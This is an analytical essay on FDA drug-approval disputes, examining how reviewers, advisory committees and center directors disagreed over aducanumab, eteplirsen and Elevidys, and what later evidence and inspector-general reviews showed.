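Since 2007, the law has required the FDA either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee or to explain in its decision letter why it did not. The explanations have been broad. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that researchers studying the decline in referrals questioned whether the agency had stable, transparent criteria for choosing which drugs to refer. A manager who expects a negative vote can avoid it by not holding a meeting, which is much harder for outsiders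 to notice than overriding a vote.

Those counts end in 2021, but the FDA was still asking committees to vote on individual products in 2026. In July, its gene therapy committee met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) the same month, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before that meeting, according to RAPS.

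On the peptides, the outside advisers favoured wider access on thin evidence, although such advisers are often assumed to be the more cautious party. The usefulness of a committee's vote depends on who is chosen to vote. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) described a study that found these representatives often have ties to groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has given such ties less attention in its efforts to limit industry influence.

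On September 30, 2026, the FDA began a national search for scientific members and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies on its advisory committees, in fields from cancer to medical devices (FDA, 2026). The search suggests that the agency intends to keep using the committees, but it doesn't show how often. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the search, has resigned effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Sara Brenner, the next acting commissioner, will take over the recruitment and the final ruling on staff appeals.

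## Aducanumab, 2021

On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm), Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The agency's statisticians had recommended against approval, and none of the 11 advisers who voted had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Outsiders can follow the dispute unusually closely because two U.S. House committees obtained the FDA's internal papers and published some of them.

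### Two trials with opposite results

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid beta builds up into plaques in the brain. Aducanumab is an antibody that helps clear them. Many scientists thought the plaques drove the disease, but a long series of earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed, and existing treatments only eased symptoms.

In 2015, Biogen began two large trials with the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. People with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The main measure was the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of how well a person thinks and copes with daily life. Higher scores are worse.

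Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis of about half the participants indicated that neither would succeed. That analysis was based on the assumption that the drug would work about equally well in both trials. Doctors had kept collecting data during the analysis, and the fuller results favored the drug in one trial but not in the other.

| | Study 301 | Study 302 |
|---|---|---|
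| Participants | 1,647 | 1,638 |
| High dose compared with placebo | Slightly more decline | 0.39 points (22%) less decline |
| p-value for the high dose | 0.83 | 0.012 |
| Low dose compared with placebo | Slightly less decline, not statistically significant | Slightly less decline, not statistically significant |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. The FDA normally wants two convincing trials, or one trial plus confirmatory evidence, partly because a single good result may be luck. Biogen also had Study 103, an early trial of 197 people in which the high dose seemed to slow decline, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety and dosing.

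### A year of joint analysis

Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's Office of Neuroscience and would sign the decision, thought Study 302 might be "a home run". In June 2019 his office gave Biogen a list of five possible conclusions, ranging from full approval to a finding that the drug was ineffective. The FDA and Biogen then formed a joint working group to analyse the data.

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, joined the small team that would run the work with Biogen. The team first examined whether stopping the trials early had made the data unusable, and the statisticians agreed that it had not. *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA papers from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, contains the record of the team's first session.

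The group then tried to explain why Study 301 had failed. From about October 2019, the FDA's neurology reviewers did most of this work without the statisticians. Massie later told the FDA's internal investigators that the neurology division had said it no longer needed his team. The clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, recalled that the statisticians had not engaged with these analyses and may have been uncomfortable with them.

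Massie had already told colleagues in the Office of Biostatistics, at a meeting in September 2019, that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. The neurology reviewers did not attend. A month later, the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval. The two groups of reviewers had therefore reached opposite views about nine months before Biogen completed its application in July 2020. The statisticians voiced reservations in formal meetings with Biogen, but the investigators found no evidence that the two groups discussed their conflicting conclusions in October 2019.

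The statisticians recalled that Dunn told them in July 2020 to focus on Study 302 and said they did not have to review Study 301. They reviewed both. Dunn's office did not realize how much the two sides disagreed until Massie handed in a separate review, about ten days before the advisory committee's briefing papers were due.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Krudys found Study 302 exceptionally persuasive and recommended standard approval, as did the FDA's clinical pharmacology reviewers. They thought differences in dosing had contributed to the failure of Study 301. Biogen had at first given carriers of the APOE ε4 gene variant a lower maximum dose because they are more prone to the drug's main side effect, swelling or small bleeds in the brain. When Biogen raised the limit, Study 301 was further along than Study 302, so fewer of its patients received a full course at the high dose.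 Those who did seemed to benefit about as much as similar patients in Study 302. Study 301's high-dose group also included a few patients with unusually fast decline.

Massie objected that this explanation gave up the protection of randomization. Patients who manage many full doses may differ from those who don't, so comparing them with placebo patients can mislead. He also tested the dosing explanation and found results that did not fit it. After Biogen raised the limit, the low dose did better than the high dose in Study 302. People without the gene variant could take the high dose throughout, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. Excluding three of the four fastest decliners did not change the result of Study 301.

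He also had doubts about Study 302. Its placebo group declined faster after the dosing change, which could have made the drug look better than it was. The neurology division answered that the decline stayed within the range Biogen had assumed when planning the trial. It also argued that Study 301's result was sensitive to fast decliners if one tried a range of definitions for that group.

Massie's counterexamples were also unplanned comparisons, so they could not disprove the dosing explanation. But they made it much less convincing, because they came from the same data and pointed the other way.

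The pharmacology reviewers used simulations to estimate how likely a useless drug was to produce such a favourable set of results, and concluded that it was extremely unlikely. The statisticians replied that the calculation severely underestimated the role of chance, because their colleagues had redefined a false positive after seeing the data and had left out some outcomes that should have counted.

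The two sides also disagreed about whether plaque loss was linked to slower decline. The pharmacology reviewers found that groups of patients who lost more plaque declined less. Massie looked at individual patients in Study 302 and found little or no correlation between plaque loss and decline. The pharmacology reviewers answered that patient-level comparisons can hide a real effect that shows up across a population. The question seemed secondary in 2020, when Biogen was seeking approval on the basis of slower decline, but the approval later depended on it.

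### How Massie's objection reached the committee

The FDA usually gives an advisory committee its own briefing document, separate from the company's. For aducanumab, Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a single document together. Only the FDA's cancer office had done this before, nine times, according to the two House committees' staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). Biogen could read the FDA's draft responses while writing its own sections. In October 2020 the agency asked Biogen to take a paragraph that FDA staff had drafted and move it into a section under the company's name.

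The statisticians first saw the joint document two or three days before their comments were due. Massie's review was the last appendix, starting on page 246 of more than 300. The FDA's internal investigators concluded that a joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance", because the agency had no single view to present.

The meeting took place online on November 6, 2020. Dunn was the only FDA official to present live, according to Pink Sheet's *Flaws of Virtual Advisory Committees Highlighted at Aducanumab Panel*. The statisticians would normally have presented their view that morning, but Massie's talk was a recording the FDA had released beforehand. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the agency's presentation "terrifically one-sided", Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

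The committee still relied heavily on Massie's written review. Members referred to it repeatedly in their questions and comments, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, and at least three thanked him in their closing remarks. The experts found the review even though it was buried in an appendix, but it helped that one member had the training to assess its argument and press it in public.

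### The questions and the votes

The committee voted on four questions. The wording below shortens the text in FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), and the counts come from Oakes.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken by itself, "without regard for Study 301", is Study 302 strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
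| Has Biogen shown strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect, meaning an effect on the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the biological effect, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question drew complaints because it asked members to judge Study 302 while ignoring a failed trial of the same design. Michael Gold, the committee's non-voting industry representative, had serious doubts about separating the two trials. Some "no" votes may have been objections to the question as much as to Study 302. The fourth question, on which nobody voted yes, is a better guide to the committee's view because it let members consider all the evidence.

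The FDA did not ask committee members whether it should approve aducanumab or whether removing plaque was likely to help patients. In answering the third question, members could agree that the drug cleared plaque without believing that this would slow anyone's decline. Dunn told them the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's*.

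### The move to accelerated approval

Biogen had applied for standard approval, which requires substantial evidence that a drug benefits patients. The FDA can also grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

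After the committee's vote, the drug center took the case to an internal council of senior officials, which met on March 31 and April 7, 2021. According to the minutes that the House committees published, members agreed that Study 302 was positive and Study 301 negative. One member thought Biogen had met the standard for approval, but most did not, and most recommended a third trial. One member argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take a drug that did not help them and could harm them.

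One senior leader suggested accelerated approval, pointing out that patients with an irreversible disease were willing to accept some uncertainty. The council did not discuss the suggestion further because nobody had prepared the option for the meeting.

Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug center, held a briefing on April 26 to decide the matter. She supported accelerated approval, as did the directors of the agency's biologics and cancer centers and the heads of the drug center's clinical pharmacology and medical policy offices. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, finding the evidence insufficient for any kind of approval, including accelerated approval. Two days later, the FDA told Biogen about the new route. The agency had considered the drug for standard approval for nine months and switched to accelerated approval in three weeks, according to the committees'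 staff report.

Dunn signed the approval on June 7. By then, agency staff held three positions. Krudys and the pharmacology reviewers thought the drug deserved standard approval, although Krudys also accepted accelerated approval. Dunn, Cavazzoni and Peter Stein, who headed the Office of New Drugs, chose accelerated approval. The Office of Biostatistics opposed any approval. None of the statisticians filed a formal dispute, so the disagreement never went to an agency-level appeal.

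### The case for approving it

Stein wrote in a decision memo that the clinical data were "not sufficiently compelling or persuasive" for standard approval, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (2021). In a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) explained that officials had reconsidered accelerated approval because the two trials' results conflicted. He acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed that route.

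The FDA therefore accepted the committee's answer on clinical benefit but approved the drug on grounds it had not asked the committee to consider, which makes the approval an unusual kind of override. The agency most clearly overrode its statisticians, whose director had considered accelerated approval and rejected it.

Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni gave the fullest defence of the approval in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021). They argued that the law requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced plaque in all three trials. Earlier amyloid drugs had failed, but they had removed little or no plaque, and newer drugs that removed more had shown signs of slowing decline. Some of this evidence emerged after the committee met, when Eli Lilly announced trial results for a similar drug, donanemab, in January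 2021.

The three officials also argued that if the FDA required a third trial first and the drug turned out to work, patients would have lost years of memory and independence that no later treatment could restore. Patients and families had told the agency they would accept some doubt in exchange for earlier access. The officials saw this trade-off as the purpose of accelerated approval, and a confirmatory trial would still follow.

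### The case against

The strongest evidence against plaque as a surrogate came from Biogen's own failed trial. In Study 301, the high dose cleared plaque, but patients who took it did slightly worse than those on placebo. Defenders could again attribute this to lower exposure to the high dose, but Massie had already challenged that explanation and the committee had declined to rely on it. The dispute over Study 301 still mattered under accelerated approval, because the FDA needed a reason to think that clearing plaque would help patients.

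The FDA also approved aducanumab without revising its 2018 guidance, which had told companies that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would be reasonably likely to predict benefit. Officials may change their minds when new data arrive, but the agency should have held a hearing before outside experts on this change. It had time to do so, since it gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial.

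The drug also carried risks, which are easier to justify when a drug has a proven benefit. In the two large trials, brain swelling or small bleeds showed up on the scans of 41 percent of patients who took aducanumab, compared with 10 percent on placebo. About three quarters of these cases caused no symptoms, and Dunn and colleagues reported that serious symptoms were rare.

The FDA approved aducanumab "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease" in general, though Biogen had tested it only in people with early symptoms. The agency had suggested the broad wording. Biogen's staff worried privately that a broad label would damage the company's credibility, but they did not object. In July 2021, after public criticism, the FDA revised the label at Biogen's request to steer treatment towards patients like those in the trials.

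The approval was probably defensible under the wording of the law, because neither Congress nor the FDA has defined how likely "reasonably likely" is. But the officials who approved the drug had less evidence for the surrogate than their confident public explanation suggested.

### What happened to the drug

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large hospitals, some insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover the drug.

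Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year, then halved the price from January 2022. The company had estimated that sales might peak at $18 billion a year, but it took in $3 million from the drug in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85 percent of the drug's patients, so the decision removed most of its market. A month later, the company told investors it was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug.

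The FDA approved aducanumab on the understanding that a confirmatory trial would later resolve the doubt about the drug. But the company could abandon the trial when the drug stopped making commercial sense, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would end the trial and stop selling aducanumab. The FDA had not found that the drug failed, and it never received the trial result.

### Was the decision wrong?

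A wrong decision, a bad process and a poor record are separate faults that need different evidence, though critics often treat the aducanumab case as a single failure.

Evidence about the decision has come mainly from related drugs. Lecanemab, which Biogen developed with Eisai, also clears plaque. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and standard approval later that year, after a trial of 1,795 people confirmed a benefit. This time the advisory committee backed the drug. The FDA saw the data as vindicating its approach, according to a headline in Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*. The FDA gave donanemab, another related drug, standard approval in 2024.

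These results support the officials' view that removing plaque can slow decline, and they make it more likely that Study 302 detected a real effect. But they do not show that aducanumab works, because it is a different antibody and half of its large-scale evidence is negative. Clearing plaque also does not guarantee that a drug will work. Roche's gantenerumab, another amyloid antibody, failed in two trials in 2022.

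Massie argued that Biogen had not provided substantial evidence and needed to run another trial. The later drugs also don't refute this, because he could be right even if aducanumab works. Lecanemab received standard approval based on a further large trial, much as Massie had recommended for aducanumab.

In hindsight, waiting would have harmed patients less than the FDA feared. Lecanemab reached the market 19 months after aducanumab's approval, and very few people took aducanumab in between. Officials could not have known this in June 2021, when lecanemab's large trial had not finished.

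### Was the process bad?

The evidence of a bad process is much stronger. The neurology reviewers spent a year with the company developing explanations for a failed trial, then had to judge them. Someone who has helped build an argument is badly placed to notice its flaws, although working closely with a company is normal and can reveal facts that a reviewer would otherwise miss. The statisticians could have checked the explanations, but they had dropped out of the working sessions.

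The disagreement also reached senior managers too late. Under the drug center's policy, reviewers who could not agree were supposed to take the matter up the hierarchy, but the dispute went no higher than the head of neuroscience on one side and a statistics division director on the other. The Office of New Drugs first learned of it around the time the briefing papers went to the committee. Both Krudys and Massie told investigators that delaying the meeting to seek agreement would have been very difficult, because the FDA had committed to finishing its review by December, though it did not reach a decision until June.

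Either side could have acted sooner. Massie presented his conclusion to his own office in September 2019, and its leaders, who attended, could have taken the matter to the center director more than a year before the committee met. Dunn had the final say and ran the working group, so he had the best opportunity to ask the statisticians for their overall view.

The advocacy group Public Citizen complained about the FDA's collaboration with Biogen, and Cavazzoni asked the center's medical policy office to investigate. The office finished its internal investigation on May 30, 2021, eight days before the approval. It found the contacts appropriate but criticized the late escalation and the joint briefing document. The criticisms deserve more weight than the finding that the contacts were appropriate, because they came from inside the center, and Cavazzoni and the head of the office had both backed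 accelerated approval in April.

The FDA might have approved aducanumab even with a better process, since Cavazzoni and the heads of two other centers heard the statisticians' dissent on April 26 and still supported approval. But if they had heard it earlier, the FDA might have put the surrogate question to the advisory committee in November, or called a second meeting once it began considering accelerated approval.

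### Was the record poor?

The scientific disagreement was recorded well enough that an outsider can reconstruct who believed what, and why. Massie's review was public before the committee met, and the approval file shows that his office's director opposed even accelerated approval. The file also contains the reasons Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni gave for disagreeing. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* described an extensive effort by FDA reviewers to answer the committee's criticisms in writing.

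The FDA kept poor records of its dealings with Biogen. In an 18-month investigation, House staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. They found no official record of the content of at least 66 calls and email exchanges. Biogen took the minutes of the working group's meetings, and FDA staff did not file all of them. The agency could not say how many contacts it had with Biogen in total.

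Because of these gaps, nobody can fully check the FDA's claim that the contacts were appropriate. An agency that relies on an applicant's notes has little other evidence if the two later remember a meeting differently, though missing minutes are not evidence that anyone acted improperly. The House committees' staff recommended that the FDA record all substantive contacts and set rules for joint briefing documents.

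### The Inspector General's sample

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, then checked whether other accelerated approvals had similar problems. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), reviewed the files of 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug center had approved this way and raised concerns about three: aducanumab, the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent premature birth.

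Three of the 24 approvals reviewed had problems, but that rate can't be generalized to all accelerated approvals because the drugs weren't all chosen at random. The investigators chose ten because people they interviewed had called those approvals concerning, and all three problem cases were among them. They picked the other 14 at random from the remaining 268 and found no such concerns. That is reassuring, but 14 is a small sample. If nearly a fifth of the remaining drugs had similar problems, a random draw of 14 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

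The investigators also checked the FDA's process for unplanned analyses, unresolved objections and missing meeting records, but did not assess whether its decisions were right. For the premature birth drug, reviewers objected through more than one round of review but eventually all supported approval, partly because a later trial would address their doubts. That trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until April 2023.

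HHS OIG made two recommendations. The FDA agreed to keep proper records of its meetings with companies, but refused to define circumstances in which a council of senior officials from across the agency, which Congress had created in 2022, would have to advise on a drug. HHS OIG had suggested three such circumstances, all of which aducanumab would have met: a divided review team, serious concerns from an advisory committee, and reliance on analyses outside the company's original plan.

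The FDA replied that involving leaders from other centers would waste scarce resources. It added that a center director who had advised on a drug might later be unable to hear an appeal over its withdrawal. The agency was willing to have the responsible center's own leaders advise on such cases instead. That would have added little for aducanumab, since those leaders had reviewed the case and approved the drug. The council might not have stopped the approval either, because the heads of two other centers also supported it. The council's main advantage would be to require advice from outside the center instead of leaving that choice to managers.

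According to its online summary of the study, HHS OIG closed both recommendations on May 18, 2026, the one on meeting records as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented.

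## Eteplirsen, Elevidys and the vaccine decisions of 2025 and 2026

The statisticians who opposed aducanumab never filed a formal dispute. Five years earlier, Ellis Unger, who headed one of the FDA's drug review offices, had filed one over eteplirsen, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, and took it to the commissioner. His case is probably the fullest public example of a dissent that an agency recorded, passed upward, answered and overruled. FDA center directors have since overruled reviewers on a gene therapy for the same disease and on several vaccines, where the director was more cautious than the staff.

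### The evidence for eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells have little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects the cells from the strain of contracting. Patients lose the ability to walk and die of heart or breathing failure, usually before age 40. In 2016 doctors could slow the decline with steroids but had no approved drug for the underlying defect.

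Eteplirsen, from Sarepta Therapeutics, makes cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can make a shortened form of the protein. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease than Duchenne, have a similar short form. About 13 percent of Duchenne patients have a mutation the drug could help with.

Sarepta's main trial of eteplirsen had 12 boys. Four took a low dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks all of them took the drug. The treated boys did no better on the trial's main measure, the distance they could walk in six minutes. The excitement about eteplirsen came from a 2013 paper that reported a large rise in dystrophin. The FDA had three pathologists re-read the images without knowing when each sample was taken, and the pathologists found a much weaker effect, and only at the lower dose.

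Later tests showed that dystrophin results depended heavily on the method used. One method counts the muscle fibres that contain any dystrophin, while another, the Western blot, measures how much dystrophin there is.

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 paper | Fibres with any dystrophin | 23% of normal |
| Same trial, week 180 | Fibres with any dystrophin | 17.4%, compared with 1.1% in untreated samples |
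| Same trial, week 180 | Amount of dystrophin | 0.93% of normal |
| Study 301, 12 other boys, week 48 | Rise in the amount of dystrophin | 0.22–0.32% of normal |

In April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval of eteplirsen. The consumer representative and the two patient representatives cast three of the six votes in favour. The committee also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the trial's clinical results did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Sarepta submitted the Study 301 results two months later, so the members never voted on the most reliable dystrophin data.

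### Why Woodcock and Unger disagreed

Borio (2016) reconstructed the dispute for the commissioner in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*. The FDA published her report with Unger's appeal and the decision memo by Janet Woodcock, the drug center director who overruled him.

Unger and Woodcock both accepted dystrophin as a suitable surrogate endpoint, and both thought Study 301 had shown a real increase in it. They disagreed about whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

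Woodcock argued that nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy needed. Experts often cited a minimum of 10 percent of normal, but she thought that figure came from older tests that overestimated low levels. She concluded that differences between zero and 10 percent probably mattered, and that even a short delay in losing the ability to walk would be valuable. She told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving useless drugs but often give little thought to the mistake of refusing a drug that works.

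She was also thinking about drug development. She told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without an approval it would not have enough money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs.

Unger replied that Woodcock had never connected an increase of three parts in a thousand to any benefit. A trace of an enzyme might help, but dystrophin is a structural protein. He compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under ten inches of snow. After about three and a half years on eteplirsen, the boys in the first trial had declined much as untreated boys would. Of the five who had best kept their ability to walk, two had the highest dystrophin levels in the trial, but three had almost none.

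He also thought the drug could do harm. Many boys received their weekly infusions through implanted catheters, which can cause serious infections, and families who believed in the drug might cut back on steroids. He cited an operation from the 1990s in which surgeons used a laser to make channels in the heart muscle. Patients reported large improvements, but controlled studies later found no benefit. In a review of those studies, 6.8 percent of the patients who had the operation died within 30 days, compared with 0.8 percent of those who did not.

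Unger weakened his argument by relying on the 10 percent figure, which depends on comparing results from different laboratories, even though he wrote that such results could not be compared. But Woodcock's argument had a larger gap. If nobody knows how much dystrophin is enough, a small increase might help, but that is not a reason to think it probably will. Unger seems to have had the better case, since the law requires the company to supply the evidence. Woodcock's point about wrongly refusing a useful drug is serious, but it supports tolerating more doubt about a benefit, not concluding that the benefit is likely.

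### What the dispute board found

On May 4, 2016, before she had seen drafts of the review team's final reviews, Woodcock told the team that she intended to approve eteplirsen. Unger and his colleagues urged her to wait for data from Study 301. In June she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to grant accelerated approval within four business days if the new data showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The results disappointed her, and she took longer than four business days, but she still decided to approve the drug.

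Unger appealed on July 18. The drug center's procedure would have ended with a ruling by Woodcock, so she and Unger agreed to skip it. The appeal went directly to the agency's review board, which Borio chaired as acting chief scientist.

The board found that Unger had an adequate chance to present his views and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, so it recommended against sending the case back to her. Unger had conceded that he had an adequate chance, and he told the board that nothing in his appeal would have changed her mind.

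But the board was troubled by how she had run the review. Woodcock acknowledged that she had leaned towards approval since 2014 and had tried to persuade the team to agree. She had directed the reviewers to join her at between six and twelve meetings with patient groups, often with boys who had the disease. One reviewer told the board anonymously that these meetings were "intimidating".

The board feared that Woodcock's early involvement had discouraged scientific debate, and it had some evidence for this. When she circulated her draft decision memo, only three people sent comments, and only John Jenkins, who headed the Office of New Drugs, criticized her reasoning. An anonymous reviewer who knew the research on dystrophin levels well thought parts of her argument were new, but kept quiet because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. An agency's file can therefore include every written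 objection and still lack the ones people thought were pointless to write down.

The board attributed Unger's opportunity to object partly to his perseverance "and perhaps dint of personality". He was also a senior official whose boss supported him. A procedure that works for someone like him may not work for a junior reviewer.

The appeal also exposed a gap in the rules, which assumed that a center director would settle disputes between other people. Here the director was one of the two parties, and Borio wrote that Woodcock had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board could examine only the process, so Unger's appeal was about to end without any independent review of his scientific argument. The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Writing separately as acting chief scientist, Borio said the evidence did not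 support approval.

### Why Califf deferred

Califf upheld Woodcock's decision on September 16, 2016, and the FDA approved eteplirsen three days later. He wrote that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He found that her involvement fitted her well-known hands-on style and that she had not given in to outside pressure, BioPharma Dive reported. In November he gave another reason for deferring to her, saying that a political appointee should not be "delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016)).

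His last reason is a good general principle, since a commissioner who overturned scientific decisions could easily do so for political reasons. But all three reasons explain only why Califf did not judge the science himself, not why he declined to appoint the expert panel the board had suggested. That panel would have supplied the expertise he lacked and kept the judgment away from a political appointee. If commissioners always defer like this, an appeal against a center director cannot succeed on scientific grounds.

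Unger had seen a draft of the ruling and objected to it two days before Califf signed. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* quoted an email to Califf in which he warned of a precedent for approving rare-disease drugs on a center director's opinion alone. Califf shared some of this concern, writing that the "serious shortcomings" in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent, according to Lincoln Daily News. Lincoln Daily News also reported that the lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, had recently left the agency.

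Unger won on a smaller point. In his memo, Califf called for a correction or retraction of the 2013 paper (BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*), and the journal's editor agreed that November to correct it (BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA’s Criticism Uncovered*). The correction gave later researchers and families a more accurate account of the trial.

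### Ten years of waiting for confirmation

When the FDA approved eteplirsen, it required Sarepta to run another trial and warned that it might withdraw the drug if the trial failed to show a benefit (RAPS's *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval*). The results were due in 2021 (Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*), but Sarepta did not start the trial until July 2020. In January 2024, NeurologyLive (2024) gave late 2024 as the expected completion date, but the trial registry gives September 7, 2026 (DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*). By then, patients had been taking the drug for ten years, at a cost of about $300,000 a year, without a finished confirmatory trial.

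The trial resembles one that Unger proposed in 2016 to compare the approved dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram with much higher exposure. Sarepta tested weekly doses of 100 and 200 milligrams per kilogram and enrolled 160 people.

If boys on the higher doses in this trial decline more slowly, that would be good evidence that eteplirsen can work, but it would also support Unger's view that the FDA had approved too low a dose. If all the groups do equally well, the result wouldn't show whether the drug helps at every dose or at none, because nobody takes a placebo.

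The FDA also granted accelerated approval to two similar Sarepta drugs, golodirsen (Vyondys 53) in 2019 and casimersen (Amondys 45) in 2021, which skip other sections of the dystrophin gene. In late 2025 Sarepta announced that the drugs' nine-year confirmatory trial had not shown a statistically significant benefit over placebo on its main measure, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The trial might have missed a modest effect, because Duchenne progresses at very different speeds in different boys. Even so, the result makes Woodcock's assumption about small increases in dystrophin harder to defend.

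Sarepta nevertheless asked the FDA to convert both drugs to standard approval, citing further data from the trial and experience with patients outside it. The agency expects to decide by February 28, 2027, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45* (2026). Unger had predicted that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market indefinitely whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked. So far it has stayed, although the FDA did later withdraw the premature birth drug after its confirmatory trial failed.

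### Elevidys

Woodcock's hope that approval would keep Sarepta in business seems to have come true. The company went on to develop Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne. A modified virus carries a gene for a very short version of dystrophin into muscle cells. The cells make far more protein than they do with eteplirsen, but this version does not occur naturally, so doctors could not study people born with it to learn how much it helps.

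The FDA's biologics center, directed by Peter Marks, reviewed Elevidys. Marks pushed for an advisory committee meeting, and in May 2023 the committee voted 8–6 in favour of accelerated approval. The clinical, statistical and pharmacology reviewers all recommended refusal. In an earlier trial, four- and five-year-olds seemed to do better than older boys, but the reviewers considered this exploratory comparison insufficient evidence, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s Elevidys*. In June, Marks overruled them and approved the therapy for four- and five-year-old boys who could walk.

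Marks wrote in *Center Director Decisional Memo* that he had read the reviews from three of his center's offices and advice from specialists at the drug center. This was a better order than in 2016, when Woodcock announced her intention before the reviewers had finished drafting. Marks also limited the approval to the patients for whom he saw the best evidence.

Results from a larger trial, EMBARK, came out a few months later. The trial compared Elevidys with placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven who could walk. After a year, treated boys were 0.65 points ahead on the main measure, a 34-point scale of movement. A difference that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24).

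Despite this result, Sarepta applied for a much wider approval. Three review teams and two senior officials recommended refusal because the clinical data were insufficient and conflicting, BioPharma Dive reported. Singer and Wang completed the clinical review, *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (2024), on June 18, 2024. Two days later, Marks gave Elevidys standard approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. As Public Citizen pointed out, the published review states that Marks was "overriding the review team's recommendation", so readers do not have to infer the override from separate documents.

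Marks gave more weight to the trial's other measures. According to the FDA's memo on the decision, the treated boys' speed over a 10-metre walk or run improved by about 0.17 metres per second more than the placebo group's. They also climbed a set of four steps faster, and a blood marker of muscle damage fell much further. All three differences had p-values below 0.01.

Results like these are hard to dismiss as luck, but they deserve less weight when a trial misses its main goal. A company that measures many outcomes can usually find some that look good, and related tests of leg strength are not independent evidence. Marks's case was reasonable for young boys who could walk but much weaker for patients who could not, because EMBARK included none of them.

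In 2025 two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying it for such patients in June. In July, after a man in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy also died, the FDA asked the company to halt all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then paused them for about a week, until the agency agreed that treatment could resume for boys who could walk. In November the FDA removed patients who cannot walk from the label and added its most serious type of warning for liver injury.

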